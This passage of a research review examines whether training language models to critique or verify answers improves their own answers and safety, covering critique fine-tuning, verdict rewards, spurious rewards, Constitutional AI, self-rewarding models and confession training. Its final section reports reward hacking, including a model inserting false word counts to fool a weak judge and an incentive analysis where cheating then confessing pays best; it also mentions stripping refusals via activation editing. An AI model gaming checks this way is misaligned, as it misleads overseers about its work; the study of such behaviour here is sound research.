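| S1.1-3B | S1.1-32B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | the model itself | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | the model itself | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | the model itself | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

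The top two rows average five mathematics benchmarks, and the others average three mathematics benchmarks and one in science. (For the untrained S1.1-3B, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print an average of 35.4, but the five scores they list average 39.7.)

In the top two rows, the teacher's solutions helped, while its critiques had almost no effect or did slight harm. That contradicts the original result, though there are reasons not to give this evidence full weight. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used the same training settings for every method. Critique training was sensitive to those settings, and its average fell from 39.3 to 30.1 when they made the training steps five times larger. Their two models had also already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, unlike the base models in the original experiment.

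They confirmed a large gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. The untrained model averaged 27.8 on their five benchmarks, and Wang, Yue and Chen's trained copy averaged 48.9. A new copy trained on S1.1-32B's critiques averaged 42.2, calculated from its individual scores (the paper prints 46.9). They didn't train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on S1.1-32B's solutions for comparison, so the result doesn't show what causes the gain.

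The results with no outside teacher are the best evidence against distillation. At seven billion parameters, training on critiques scored 2.6 points higher than training on solutions by the same model, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's reasoning. But these critiques still contain demonstrations, because a critique of a wrong solution passed the filter only if it went on to reach the right answer. Training on 1,000 critiques of wrong solutions alone brought the average to 60.8. These critiques also cover problems the model had just got wrong, while the control covers problems it had got right, so the critiques may have dealt with harder material. A fair test of transfer would require removing the corrections from the critiques, which Wang, Song and colleagues did not do.

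When they brought in a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, its critiques and its solutions were nearly equal, with 60.2% and 59.2% on AIME 2024.

The rival method of Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trains a model to write a corrected solution after seeing a flawed answer and a critique of it. At test time the model sees only the problem. In one control, much like the shuffled control described earlier, the team swapped in critiques of unrelated problems and kept everything else the same. The model scored 31.7% on AMC 2023, a 40-question competition test, when trained with the right critiques, 26.7% with one generic sentence in place of every critique, and 18.3% with the mismatched ones. The content of a critique evidently affects what a model learns from a demonstration, but this method never teaches the model to write critiques.

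### Critiques of a single problem

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used critiques of solutions to a single problem, although critique training should need many problems if it works by teaching mathematics. The problem gives the wind pressure on a sail at one wind speed and asks what speed would produce a different pressure on a larger sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven stronger models critiqued each one, and the team kept 600 critiques after removing faulty ones.

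Training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3 to 42.2. In the control, the same seven stronger models wrote 600 correct solutions to the sail problem, and training on those lowered the average to 22.9. This experiment also fixed two weaknesses in the same group's earlier one. The team chose which checkpoint to use by testing on problems outside the benchmarks, and they averaged scores on the small competition tests over 32 runs.

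A problem about sails can't teach a model geometry or number theory, so the critiques must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning on a single problem did nearly as well, with an average of 40.2. Some of the apparent gain also comes from a low baseline score of 27.3, since other researchers who tested the untrained model more carefully measured 32.2. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama models. The sail critiques did improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only from 17.5 to 21.7.

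The control may have failed because its texts were repetitive, since correct solutions to one problem resemble one another. Variety did help critique training. When all 100 solutions came from one model instead of ten, the average after critique training was about 38, still far above 22.9, so variety among the critiqued solutions explains only part of the difference.

The critiques do include demonstrations here, because the critics were instructed to supply the correct solution, with the final answer in a box, whenever the student's was wrong. The filter did not guarantee sound arithmetic. In the paper's sample critique, the critic approves a wind speed of 12 miles per hour and checks it by putting 12 back into the formula. The critic reports a result of 32 pounds, but the formula gives 27.

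Bringing out an existing ability would be enough for many safety purposes, since most chat models can already refuse.

### Models that already reason or follow instructions

The results are much less encouraging for models with more prior training. Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on models already strong at reasoning. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the original WebInstruct critiques, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. Those critiques are short, whereas a reasoning model relies on working through problems at length. Training the model on its own long critiques instead raised the score to 60.2%, so the loss probably came from learning to be brief rather than learning to criticize.

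Critique training can also damage other skills. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPT-4o's critiques lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, from 76.9% to 55.6%. Training on solutions left the score at 77.5%. They attribute the drop to the training objective, which teaches a model to produce reviews when users want answers. Wang, Yue and Chen had reported an improvement on the same test, from 26.6% to 33.5%, but they started from a base model, which had little instruction-following skill to lose. A developer trying to make a finished chat model safer would start from a model more like the one in the Llama experiment.

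The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing critiques with demonstrations helps. When Wang, Yue and Chen added 50,000 high-quality solutions to their critiques, the mathematics average dropped from 57.1 to 54.8. Training on the critiques first and the solutions afterwards gave an average of 51.6.

For programming, training on a mixture of writing and judging programs worked best. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it on some examples for writing working programs and on others for correctly judging finished ones. The model averaged 47.2 on coding benchmarks when 20% of the examples were judging tasks, compared with 45.7 when none were and 44.5 when all were. It averaged 44.8 before this training. The differences are small, and the team used one of the reported benchmarks to choose which saved copy of the model to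 evaluate. Still, the pattern makes sense if training a model only to judge programs makes it worse at writing them.

*OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger dataset, with 2.5 million examples that each contain a question, a program and a critique. The NVIDIA team trained models first on programs, then on programs and critiques together. The resulting models write good code, but the team did not run the second stage without critiques, so the results don't show whether the critiques contributed.

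### Reviewing answers at test time

A model that has learned to critique could also review its own answers before giving them. Wang, Yue and Chen tried two ways of doing this with their critique-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one, the model solved the problem, criticized its solution and corrected it in a single response. In the other, it criticized the finished solution separately and, if it found a fault, solved the problem again, up to eight times.

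Neither way of reviewing answers improved the model's score on MATH. With a little randomness in its output, which the retries needed, the model scored 78.8% when it simply answered, 77.2% when it answered and reviewed in a single response, and 77.9% with retries. With no randomness, it scored 80.2% by simply answering. With more randomness, reviewing raised the Minerva-Math score by up to half a point but still lowered the MATH score.

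The model sometimes approved its own wrong answers and rejected its correct ones. One problem asks how many pairings someone can make from four bowls and four glasses. The model once answered one and approved that answer. Another time it correctly answered 16 and rejected that answer.

Ruan and colleagues had a similar failure with programs. Their model wrote ten solutions to each problem and judged each solution 64 times, but choosing the solution with the most favorable verdicts did not improve its score. Ahmad and colleagues had more success choosing among ten programs this way. Their largest model's score rose from 61.3% to 67.4% on Python problems, but only from 59.8% to 60.6% on C++ problems.

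Critique training can therefore improve a model's answers without making it reliable at reviewing them. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the training helps while the model is still working toward an answer. Their model did reason longer than the one trained only to write programs, and it put more explanatory comments in its code.

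## Rewarding correct verdicts instead of correct answers

The critiques in the mathematics experiments often contained solutions, so a model that imitated them could learn from its teacher how to solve problems as well as how to judge solutions. Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives the model no critiques to imitate. The model is given a problem and a proposed solution, writes its own reasoning, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers need the known answer to score the verdict, but the model receives only the score.

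If this training improves the model's own solutions, the improvement can't come from a teacher's worked solutions, but it could still come from solutions the model works out while checking.

### From eight verdicts to a training signal

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of the group comparison described in the first section. The model writes several verdicts about the same solution, and each verdict gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

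A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the verdict's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If six of eight verdicts are right, μ = 0.75 and σ = √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each right verdict has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73. Training makes the six right outputs more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with each wrong output counting three times as much as each right one. If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

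The advantage applies to the whole output, including the reasoning before the verdict, so rewarding a single word can change how a model reasons. But the signal is noisy, because a model that guesses between two verdicts will be right about half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the model has to produce the answer to a competition problem.

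Some systems that reward verdicts can't show whether learning to critique transfers to answering. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first rewards a critic for correct verdicts and then teaches it to give useful feedback, but a separate model writes the answers, and that model stays fixed while the critic learns.

### Verdict training against answer training

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen et al.) compares the two kinds of reward directly, using three Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and another only for judging solutions.

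At each of 1,000 training steps, the verdict-trained copy wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program checked them against the known answers. Chen and colleagues selected 128 of these solutions from varied problems, half right and half wrong, so that the model couldn't do well by approving everything. The model then wrote eight verdicts on each selected solution. Because the solutions were newly written at each step, the model always practiced on its own latest mistakes.

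The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem, and the average length of a solution.

| Model | Accuracy, answer-trained | Accuracy, verdict-trained | Tokens, answer-trained | Tokens, verdict-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

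The two kinds of training led to about the same accuracy. The differences are too small to favor either, since half of each average comes from three competition tests with only about 100 problems in total, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Which model did better also varied by benchmark. At 7 billion parameters, the verdict-trained model scored higher on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

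It is only impressive that verdict training matched answer training if answer training improved the models, and Chen and colleagues give no average accuracy for the untrained models. The closest comparison they give is for the smallest model, scored on its most common answer from 32 attempts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the untrained model scored 23.1%, the answer-trained copy 23.4% and the verdict-trained copy 25.1%. Answer training may have raised accuracy on single attempts by more than 0.3 points, because it can make a model give its most common answer more often without changing what that answer is.

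Independent evidence suggests that answer training was a weak baseline. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest of Chen and colleagues' models, and saw minimal improvement even when they rewarded correct answers. They suspect that the model's developers had already captured most of the available gains with their own reinforcement learning. So at 7 billion parameters, where the two methods nearly tied, both may have improved accuracy only a little.

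The difference in length is much larger. At 7 billion parameters, verdict-trained solutions were about a quarter as long as answer-trained ones. Chen and colleagues think the model learned to check its work only when something looked wrong, instead of performing checks that change nothing. But reinforcement learning on answers often makes solutions longer, and their main comparison doesn't include lengths for untrained models. Some of the gap may therefore come from answer training lengthening solutions.

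### Better judging and better recovery

Chen and colleagues also tested how well each model judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Untrained | Answer-trained | Verdict-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They say that learning to judge improves answers but learning to answer doesn't improve judgment. The two smaller models fit this description, but answer training raised the largest model's judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from verdict training. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* reports a result closer to that of the smaller models, with reinforcement learning on answers only marginally improving Qwen3-8B's ability to check its own work.

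If answer training barely improved the smallest model's answers, that could explain the asymmetry for that model, since there would have been little improvement to carry over to its judgment.

The test with planted errors is better evidence of transfer, because it includes the untrained model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn solutions to 1,545 problems into unfinished solutions containing mistakes, which each model then had to continue. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, and the answer-trained model only marginally more often. However, the task suits verdict training, which has the model look for mistakes in text it is given. In ordinary use, a model has to catch mistakes it has just made, which may be harder to spot than GPT-4.1's.

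Verdict training also made the smallest model useful as a reviewer of its own answers. Combining the vote among its 32 answers with its own verdicts on them raised its average on the four benchmarks from 25.1% to 26.6%. The same procedure lowered the scores of the untrained and answer-trained models by about a point. The mathematics models that learned from written critiques had gained little or nothing from reviewing their own answers.

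Chen and colleagues also combined the two rewards in three ways. Alternating phases of answer training and verdict training worked best, with averages of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 for the three model sizes. Training on verdicts for 400 steps and then on answers for 600 gave 21.6, 29.1 and 38.7, about the same as training on verdicts throughout. Using both rewards in every step was the weakest combination, at 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2, and at 7 billion parameters it was worse than either reward alone.

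### A critic of image descriptions that answers better

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and about 40,000 comparisons. Each had an image, a question about it, two answers from different models, and a label from a person or a GPT model indicating the better answer or a tie. The researchers removed GPT's written reasons for the labels from the dataset so that the model would have to produce its own.

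Choosing the labelled answer accounted for 90% of the reward, and setting out the reasoning and conclusion in the required format accounted for the other 10%. None of the reward depended on the model itself answering a question about an image.

The paper's headline gain of 5.7% is the relative increase in its average score, from 54.28 to 57.38. That average includes two benchmarks that test judging. The table averages the paper's individual scores on the other 22.

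| Version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Average on answering benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 53.4 |
| Untrained, with an instruction to reason first | 53.7 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the format | 54.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the comparisons and GPT's reasons | 52.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 56.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers (ThinkLite-VL-7B) | 56.7 |

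These controls are more informative than those in the mathematics study. Reasoning before answering accounts for some of the gain, since the instruction and the format reward each helped slightly. The remaining 2.4 points come from rewarding the verdicts. The verdict-trained model nearly matched ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same model and trained on 70,000 questions with known answers.

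Supervised fine-tuning on GPT's reasons for the same 40,000 verdicts made the model slightly worse at answering. Reinforcement learning did less damage to other skills, possibly because it selects among outputs the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward someone else's way of writing.

Wang and colleagues also tracked judging and answering during training. Both improved for about the first 200 steps. Answering peaked around step 350 and then began to decline, so more practice at judging did not always lead to better answers. As in the mathematics study, mixing the two kinds of training data was the weakest way to combine them, with an average of 55.5. Training on answers first and then on verdicts gave the best result, 57.5.

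The verdict-trained model was also good at choosing among its own answers. It averaged 54.9% on five benchmarks with one attempt and 58.3% with a majority vote over 128 attempts. Using its own verdicts to choose among the 128 raised the average to 64.0%, compared with 59.4% when the untrained model chose.

Two of the tests involved actions on a computer, which is closer to what a safety developer would want to improve. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.5% on OSWorld, where the model operates desktop software, and from 14.0% to 16.3% on Online-Mind2Web, where it uses websites. These gains are too small to be strong evidence.

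### Is checking a disguised form of solving?

Someone checking that 347 + 589 = 936 will probably add the numbers and compare the results. A model can check a mathematics solution the same way, by solving the problem itself in its reasoning. Rewarding the verdict would then also reward the model's own solution, so training on verdicts would in effect be training on answers.

Suppose the model always checks this way. If the proposed solution is correct, the verdict will be right exactly when the model's own solution is right, so the reward is identical to the one in answer training. If the proposed solution is wrong, the verdict will be right even when the model's own solution is also wrong, unless both reach the same wrong answer. The model's correct solutions therefore always earn the reward, and if half the proposed solutions are correct, its incorrect ones earn it at most half the time.

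Verdict training provides a weaker signal than answer training, but models can learn a lot from weak signals. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Verdict training could therefore match answer training even if the model learned nothing from criticism itself.

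The results at 7 billion parameters fit this account well. If checking mostly means solving, answer training should improve judgment almost as much as verdict training does, as it did for this model. The two smaller models didn't show this pattern, so they must have learned something about checking from verdict training that answer training doesn't teach. The shorter solutions and the recovery from planted errors also suggest that verdict training has effects of its own. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model solved the problem afresh before giving its verdict, which would have tested the account more directly.

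Another test would use tasks in which checking doesn't require solving, such as long logical deductions. According to the analysis in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed number of layers can verify such a deduction, but producing one is substantially harder. The Hamiltonian cycles that Razin and colleagues used are similar, because anyone can check a route by following it without knowing how to find one. Their training method was different, so the comparison is loose, but their model never generated a correct route, which is what we would expect if transfer depends on solving the problem during the check.

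Choosing between two descriptions of an image probably falls somewhere in the middle. If the answers differ on whether a photograph shows nine figurines or ten, the model has to count them, which is most of what answering the question requires. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better visual perception.

If verdict training improves mathematics only because checking an answer includes solving the problem, as the hidden-solution account holds, we should not expect the same gain from verdicts about harm. A model can recognize that the fake bank message is fraudulent without composing a safe answer, such as a refusal or an offer to explain how such scams work. Zhang and colleagues' verdict-only training made answers only slightly safer, which is consistent with this expectation. However, their model imitated bare verdicts and had no chance to reason its way to them, so a reward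 for correct verdicts about harm might do better.

### Could almost any reward have worked?

A second rival explanation concerns the models. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the base models from the critique fine-tuning experiments, with several rewards that conveyed little or nothing about the right answer. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, from a baseline of 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

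Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction, since the average advantage is zero. Suppose clipping limits the change to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 90% can then fall to the lower limit of 72%, but it can't rise to the upper limit of 108%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so on balance, tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gains disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

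Strengthening a model's existing habits helps if the habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. The untrained model was also very sensitive to its prompt. Adding a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin raised its score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as large a gain as random rewards produced.

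Other researchers dispute the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during its original training. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view with an analysis of the model's layers, and describes the training as a switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

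The effect is a serious concern for any experiment that uses only Qwen models, as Chen and colleagues' did, but there are reasons to doubt that it fully explains their results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they used, barely improved under random rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more and should weaken the bias toward what the model already tends to produce. And a meaningless reward is very unlikely to have made the smallest model 17 points more accurate at judging solutions. It is harder to rule out that such a reward improved the model's own solutions.

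Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a control run that rewards verdicts at random, although the format-only reward in the image study partly serves the same purpose. If random rewards improved the model's solutions as much as correct rewards did, learning to judge could not be the reason for the improvement. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind, along with tests on several model families.

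Wang and colleagues also tested other model families. After training on the same 40,000 comparisons, two versions of MiMo-VL, a strong image-reasoning model, each gained roughly one point on the answering benchmarks. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct rose from 47.2 to 48.4 on 20 benchmarks. The Llama result is useful because spurious rewards usually don't help Llama models in mathematics, though *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that they helped one Llama model on two other kinds of reasoning task.

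More than half of Llama's total gain came from two benchmarks, MathVision and MMMU. The untrained Qwen model also improved by two or three points on each of these when it reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues ran no format-only control for Llama, so some of its gain may also come from reasoning before answering.

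## Evaluation trained alongside generation: Constitutional AI, self-rewarding models and confessions

The models in the previous section were trained to give verdicts and received no reward for their answers. In most systems where a model evaluates answers, the model also trains on answers that the evaluations helped to choose or rewrite. This makes the results harder to interpret, because training on those answers could explain any improvement.

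### Critiques that never enter the training data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed prompt to identify what is harmful about its response, the model writes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Given another prompt to rewrite the response, it advises against the hacking. Each critique and revision follows one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and the model repeats the cycle until it has four revisions.

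Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to answer the roughly 183,000 original requests with the revisions. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers and left out the critiques. In the notation of the first section, this training minimizes G, with the revision as the safe answer y, and doesn't use C. They started from a fresh pretrained model rather than the one that had written the critiques. The critic's parameters didn't change, and a few examples in its prompt showed what a critique should look like.

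Crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. No model learned to write critiques, so the improvement came from demonstrations and is not evidence that learning to critique harmful outputs teaches models to avoid producing them.

A second stage used reinforcement learning. A model compared two answers to a harmful request and picked the one that better fit a principle. These choices trained a separate preference model, which then scored the assistant's answers. The assistant learned only from those scores. Bai and colleagues also suggested training models to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI behavior. That would have been critique training, but they left it to future work.

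"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether a model revises its answer better when it writes a critique first than when it rewrites the answer directly. A preference model with 52 billion parameters scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. In smaller models, the revisions that followed a critique were generally more harmless. In larger models, the two kinds scored about the same, with the critiqued revisions always slightly ahead.

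The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. A capable model can apparently remove harmful content when told to, whether or not it first explains the harm correctly. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step mainly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They compared revisions written with and without a critique, but not models trained on each kind, so even the small advantage of critiquing first may not appear in trained models.

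Smaller models depend more on the critique but are worse at writing one. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested the critique and revision steps on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, without training on the revisions. They first suppressed each model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activations, so that existing safety behavior would not hide the effect, and then gave the models 90 harmful requests.

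The two models built on Llama improved most. One of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before answering, gave no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mainly because their critiques did not identify the harm, and some critiques included ways to improve the harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, it had often identified the harm but kept the harmful text and added warnings, so a correct critique did not guarantee a safe answer.

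It's hard to tell how much the critiques contributed to the successes, because the revision prompt also included an instruction to refuse harmful questions, and Chacón Menke and Phan did not test that prompt without a critique. Removing refusals may also have damaged the critics. Qwen2.5's accuracy on everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, although it still answered 82.1% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. Its weak results may therefore be poor evidence of how the intact model would perform.

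### Adding judge examples to a chat model's training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their method has a model score its own answers and then train on the best and worst. Before starting this process, they checked how learning to judge had affected the model's answers.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" compares two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter base model. One copy trained on 3,200 answers written by people. The other trained on the same answers plus 1,630 judge examples, which taught it to read a request and an answer, then write a short justification and a score out of 5 based on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The copy trained only on answers had generated these justifications, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with people's rankings. No stronger model supplied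 the critiques, and the training loss covered only the target text.

Training on the judge examples improved the model's judgments of which of two answers was better. They matched people's judgments 78.7% of the time, up from 65.1% for the answers-only copy. But the model's own answers were no better. GPT-4 compared the two copies' answers to 256 requests and preferred one copy's in 30.5% of cases and the other's in 30.9%, with ties in the rest. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the answers-only copy scored 6.85 and the copy with judge examples scored 6.78.

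Yuan and colleagues welcomed this result because it meant the model could learn to judge without losing other skills. As a test of transfer, it gave an imprecise null result. With 256 requests, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is almost ten points, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, does not fit the pattern. The answers-only copy scored 50.7% and the copy with judge examples scored 60.3%. The base model had scored 56.8%, so training on the human-written answers seems to have weakened its arithmetic reasoning. The judge examples may have prevented this by having the model write reasons before a score. But the MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning was slightly lower with the judge examples, at 3.83 compared with 3.93, so the benefit did not extend to similar questions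 in conversation.

Yuan and colleagues offer a possible reason for the null result: when they mapped the training texts by similarity, the judge examples lay in a different region from the ordinary requests and answers. This resembles the middle row of the toy model in the first section, where the critique and the answer depend on different parameters and transfer is zero. But a model can use the same parameters for texts that look different, so the map is only suggestive. The judge examples also concerned the general quality of answers, and the team did not evaluate safety. Examples about harm might have had a different effect on the model's responses to harmful requests.

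Training the model on answers it had scored itself did improve its responses. The model wrote four answers to each new request and scored each one three times. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the higher-scoring answer in a pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers in 55.5% of comparisons with the starting model and the starting model's in 11.7%. Some of this gain may reflect GPT-4's preference for longer answers, since the average length more than doubled over two rounds.

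Over the same two rounds, the model's agreement with people rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although its training included no further examples of judging. Training on answers improved its judgment, as it did for the largest mathematics model rewarded for correct answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version that keeps training the judge. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. For each request, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times. The team picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the same model compared its judgments of that answer in pairs. The best and worst judgments became a training pair for judging, alongside the usual pair of answers. The control followed the same procedure but trained only on pairs of answers.

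The table shows how often a GPT-4 grader preferred each model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after an adjustment for length.

| Stage | Trained on answer pairs only | Trained on answer and judgment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final lead of four points may reflect transfer from judging to answering, or a better judge may have picked better answers to train on. Round 1 separates these effects because both versions began with the same model, which also ranked the first set of answers, so the judgment pairs were the only intended difference. The pairs added 0.9 points, well within the sampling error for a test of 805 requests. From round 2 onward, the two versions had different judges, which selected different answers. The team used judgment pairs only in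 the first two rounds, yet most of the final lead appeared in round 4. Better selection or chance could explain that more easily than practice at judging.

The starting model in the table is Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on judge examples alone. In the team's own measurement, this training raised its score from 24.6% to 25.5%. (The public leaderboard lists the original model at 22.9%, probably because of a different prompt format.) Training on judgments didn't detectably improve the answers, but it didn't damage them either, whereas training on mathematics critiques made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much worse at following instructions.

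Some later systems combine judging and answering more closely. *URPO* (2025) mixes reasoning problems, open-ended requests and ranking tasks in the same batches of reinforcement learning, and rewards the model's rankings of answers for agreeing with known rankings. Only a run without the ranking tasks could show what they contribute to the answers. *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which develops models for judging, does report results with particular kinds of data removed. Data from rejection sampling, which keeps only outputs that pass a check, improved judging and also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and ArenaHard, a set of demanding user requests. This hints at transfer from judging to answering, but only some benchmarks improved. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) treats judging as part of a model's general ability, but leaves the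 relation between a model's judgments and its own answers to future work.

### Separate rewards for answering and confessing

In the self-rewarding systems, the model's judgments determine which answers it learns to give. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method designed to prevent this. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and is then prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.

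The reward for the confession applies only to the text of the confession, and the reward for the answer does not depend on the confession. Training on the confession reward is mathematically similar to the critique objective C, with a reward in place of a target text, so it can change the answer only through shared parameters.

The separation prevents two bad incentives. If an admission lowered the reward for the answer, the model would learn to hide its faults. If the reward for the confession also counted toward the answer, the model might learn to give answers that are easy to confess to, like the vision-language model in the first section that gave obviously wrong answers and rated them as poor. But the separation also means that the model isn't rewarded for behaving better in order to have less to confess.

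Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that lets people turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds. They imagine a difficult programming task on which a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of earning the reward and a trick that fools the tests has a 50% chance. If the confession judge accepts an honest report 90% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, the model's best strategy is to cheat and admit it, for an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Cheating and denying it has an expected total of 1.0, as does making a genuine attempt and reporting it honestly.

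One of OpenAI's experiments followed a similar pattern. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weak model that counted poorly judged both the answers and the confessions. In one answer, a letter supposedly written by a chef trying tennis, the model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the lengths look right. During training, the weak judge's ratings of the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's ratings fell. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, until they disclosed nearly every failure.

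So misbehavior in the answers increased while the model became better at reporting it. The weak judge rewarded the false word counts throughout, so confession training didn't necessarily cause the increase. But learning to report a fault accurately was not enough to overcome a reward for committing it. We would need the same run without confessions to find out whether confessing reduced the misbehavior at all. OpenAI trained a control model without them, but its announcement doesn't report how often the two models misbehaved.

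The announcement's headline figure has a similar limitation. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in only 4.4% of cases on average. A model could achieve this rate by behaving well or by confessing whenever it misbehaved. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to state that it had broken an instruction. They analyzed cases with and without misbehavior separately, so the comparison measures the quality of the confessions and can't show whether misbehavior became rarer.

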